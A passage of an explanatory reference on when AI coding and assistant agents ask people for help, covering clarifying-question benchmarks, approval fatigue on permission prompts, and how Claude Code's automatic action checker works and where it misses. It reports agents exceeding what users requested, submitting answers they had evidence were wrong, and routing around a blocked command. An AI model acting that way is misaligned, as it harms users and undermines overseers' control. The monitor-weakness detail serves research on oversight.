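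| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Without the tool, models solved almost none of the tasks, which was a condition for including a task in the benchmark.

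The drop in solved tasks makes the models' judgment look worse than the recall figures do, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers has only a 14% chance of finding all four, and about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude solved 39% of the database tasks, close to the 36% estimate. GPT-5.4 solved far more than this calculation predicts, presumably because the blockers it missed were concentrated in certain tasks.

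A model may fail to ask for help because it doesn't notice a gap, or because it notices the gap and carries on anyway. When GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges in a database, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Claude was more likely to recognize that it was stuck, but it still sometimes submitted an answer despite evidence that the answer was wrong, even when it could have asked.

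Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original paper, so the leaderboard's figures aren't directly comparable with the table. But when the researchers chose the tasks, the best models solved about 85% of them with full information, so the leaders have closed most of the gap. Other strong models haven't, including GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%.

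### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 32B, an open model, when to ask. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found. For example, if it found three of four blockers with five questions, it would earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75, or 1.45 points.

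The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of each kind. Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all improved. Each copy also asked better questions on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, so the training evidently taught something more general than which database terms need defining. With so few test tasks, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

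The reward also sets a threshold for asking. In a task with four blockers, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Another question therefore raises the expected reward whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker. This threshold suits a simulated person who never tires, but a developer whose colleagues have to answer the questions might want a larger penalty for wasted ones.

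### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic had Claude classify why it had stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval for an action. Claude thus seems to have asked mostly for information or a preference, not for a check on its work.

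These figures can't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges, because nobody knows how many questions the tasks required. People's reasons for interrupting Claude offer a hint. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as people supplying missing technical context or corrections, some of which it could perhaps have asked for.

### What people catch

A person has to write an answer to a question about a missing number, but can approve an action with one click. Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

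In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic check in auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user.

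The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automatic check caught 937 (89%). The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking the testers about everything the automatic check allowed would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. People and the automatic check apparently miss some of the same commands, just as two models can share errors.

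The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for many users. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them, and they may have been less careful than a developer whose own project could be damaged. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

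Figures from real sessions suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is uncertain because a model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may work on riskier projects.

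Independent researchers have also found that people approve actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of their agent's code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal a command that deleted data or exposed a password without leaving a trace in the code.

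People caught far more in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

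The two catch rates aren't directly comparable. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the task took only minutes. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people would welcome.

### What the automatic check sees

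In auto mode, a separate model reviews actions such as shell commands before they run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, this model receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the results of those actions, such as the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's engineers also removed the agent's explanations, so that they couldn't lead the reviewing model to approve a bad action. In the engineers' tests, including the explanations and results had made the review less accurate. This separates the reviewer from the agent more strictly than a fresh-context review of the finished work does, because the reviewer doesn't read the agent's reasons.

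The check first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons for longer about anything it flagged. In March 2026, the quick step alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The second step reduced this to 0.4%, but also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

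In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 11% miss rate in the August experiment was for clearly dangerous commands, and cases where consent is unclear are probably harder for people too.

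When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. A check that blocks dangerous commands can replace some approvals, but it can't supply missing requirements, such as how long users can stay idle before the system logs them out. If the agent guesses the wrong timeout, the check won't block it, because the mistake isn't dangerous.

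### The cost rule with a fallible person

The basic cost rule assumes that the person always gets the case right. The following extension is this reference's own derivation. Suppose the reviewer catches a share *k* of wrong actions and never rejects a right one, and a caught mistake costs nothing beyond the review. Acting alone still costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. Escalating costs $c_\ell$ for the review, plus the cost of the mistakes that the reviewer misses:

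$$c_\ell + (1-p)(1-k)c_w$$

Escalating is therefore cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{k\,c_w}$$

If *k* is 1, this is the basic rule. Shaikh's version describes a helper who redoes the task, whereas a person answering a permission prompt only accepts or rejects what the agent proposes.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being right. The table shows how costly a mistake must be before asking is worthwhile.

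| Reviewer | Share of errors caught (*k*) | Cost of a mistake, relative to a review |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 1 | over 10 times |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 0.596 | over 17 times |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 0.17 | over 59 times |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 0.136 | over 74 times |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | over 200 times |

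Real reviewers also reject some correct actions, which makes asking them even less worthwhile. Yan's participants rejected about 6% of the actions the task required.

When *k* is low, the rule favors acting without asking more often, because asking would provide too little protection to justify interrupting a person. The action may still be unsafe, so a developer could instead forbid it, find a better reviewer, or add an automatic check. A check that catches 89% of errors is worth running if a mistake would cost at least about 11 times as much as the check, and the check usually costs much less than a person's time.

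Frequent escalation can also lower *k*, the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review. If the reviewer catches 17% of errors, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 94%, so an agent that is 90% sure should ask. If 50 routine prompts have reduced the catch rate to 5%, the threshold falls to 80%, and the same question is no longer worth asking. The decision to ask should therefore account for the attention a prompt takes away from later ones, as well as the time the person spends reading it.

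*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this effect using 125 hand-labeled agent actions. The imaginary reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it shows only how much fatigue could matter if they tire at this rate. It also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in a session.

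### Fewer and clearer questions

People may approve so many requests because the prompts are too frequent and too hard to understand. If so, people would pay closer attention to an agent that asked less often and explained more, and the low catch rate would be partly due to the prompts.

Some evidence suggests that approval prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information. Prompts usually show a command instead of what it will do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

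Claude Code users also seem to read some requests more closely than others. They reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan describes in ordinary language what Claude intends to do, and it appears once, while permission prompts appear dozens of times. However, users also reject plans to ask for changes, so many of these rejections are probably ordinary revisions. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but they may still miss a dangerous step in one.

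Yan's experiment tests more directly whether fewer prompts help, and its results are discouraging. In one group, a model approved eight safe actions automatically and asked participants about the other ten, which included all seven that were out of bounds. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group asked about every action, but they blocked fewer of the out-of-bounds actions (53.9% versus 59.6%). The extra time may simply reflect the harder mix of prompts.

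A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each kind of action, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. When prompted about an out-of-bounds action, they approved it 67% of the time. Writing the rules may have made them feel safer than they were. However, Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

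Participants saw at most 18 prompts, probably too few to cause the fatigue that builds up over hundreds, so showing fewer prompts might still help in a long session. All the groups also read the same plain descriptions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a better explanation helps. Participants had a higher catch rate than Anthropic's testers, which may be because the descriptions were plain, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

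Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to let an agent act. Their decisions depended on how risky the action was, whether it fit the task, and how familiar they were with the agent. The researchers recommend that prompts show what an action will change and whether the user can undo it. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a user who has approved the same command 20 times may just be tired. Users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single command, since an agent blocked from running one command may try another way of doing the same thing.

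The timing of questions may matter too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it all at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way, but asking early can prevent wasted work. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. A question before the work began could have prevented some of these problems.
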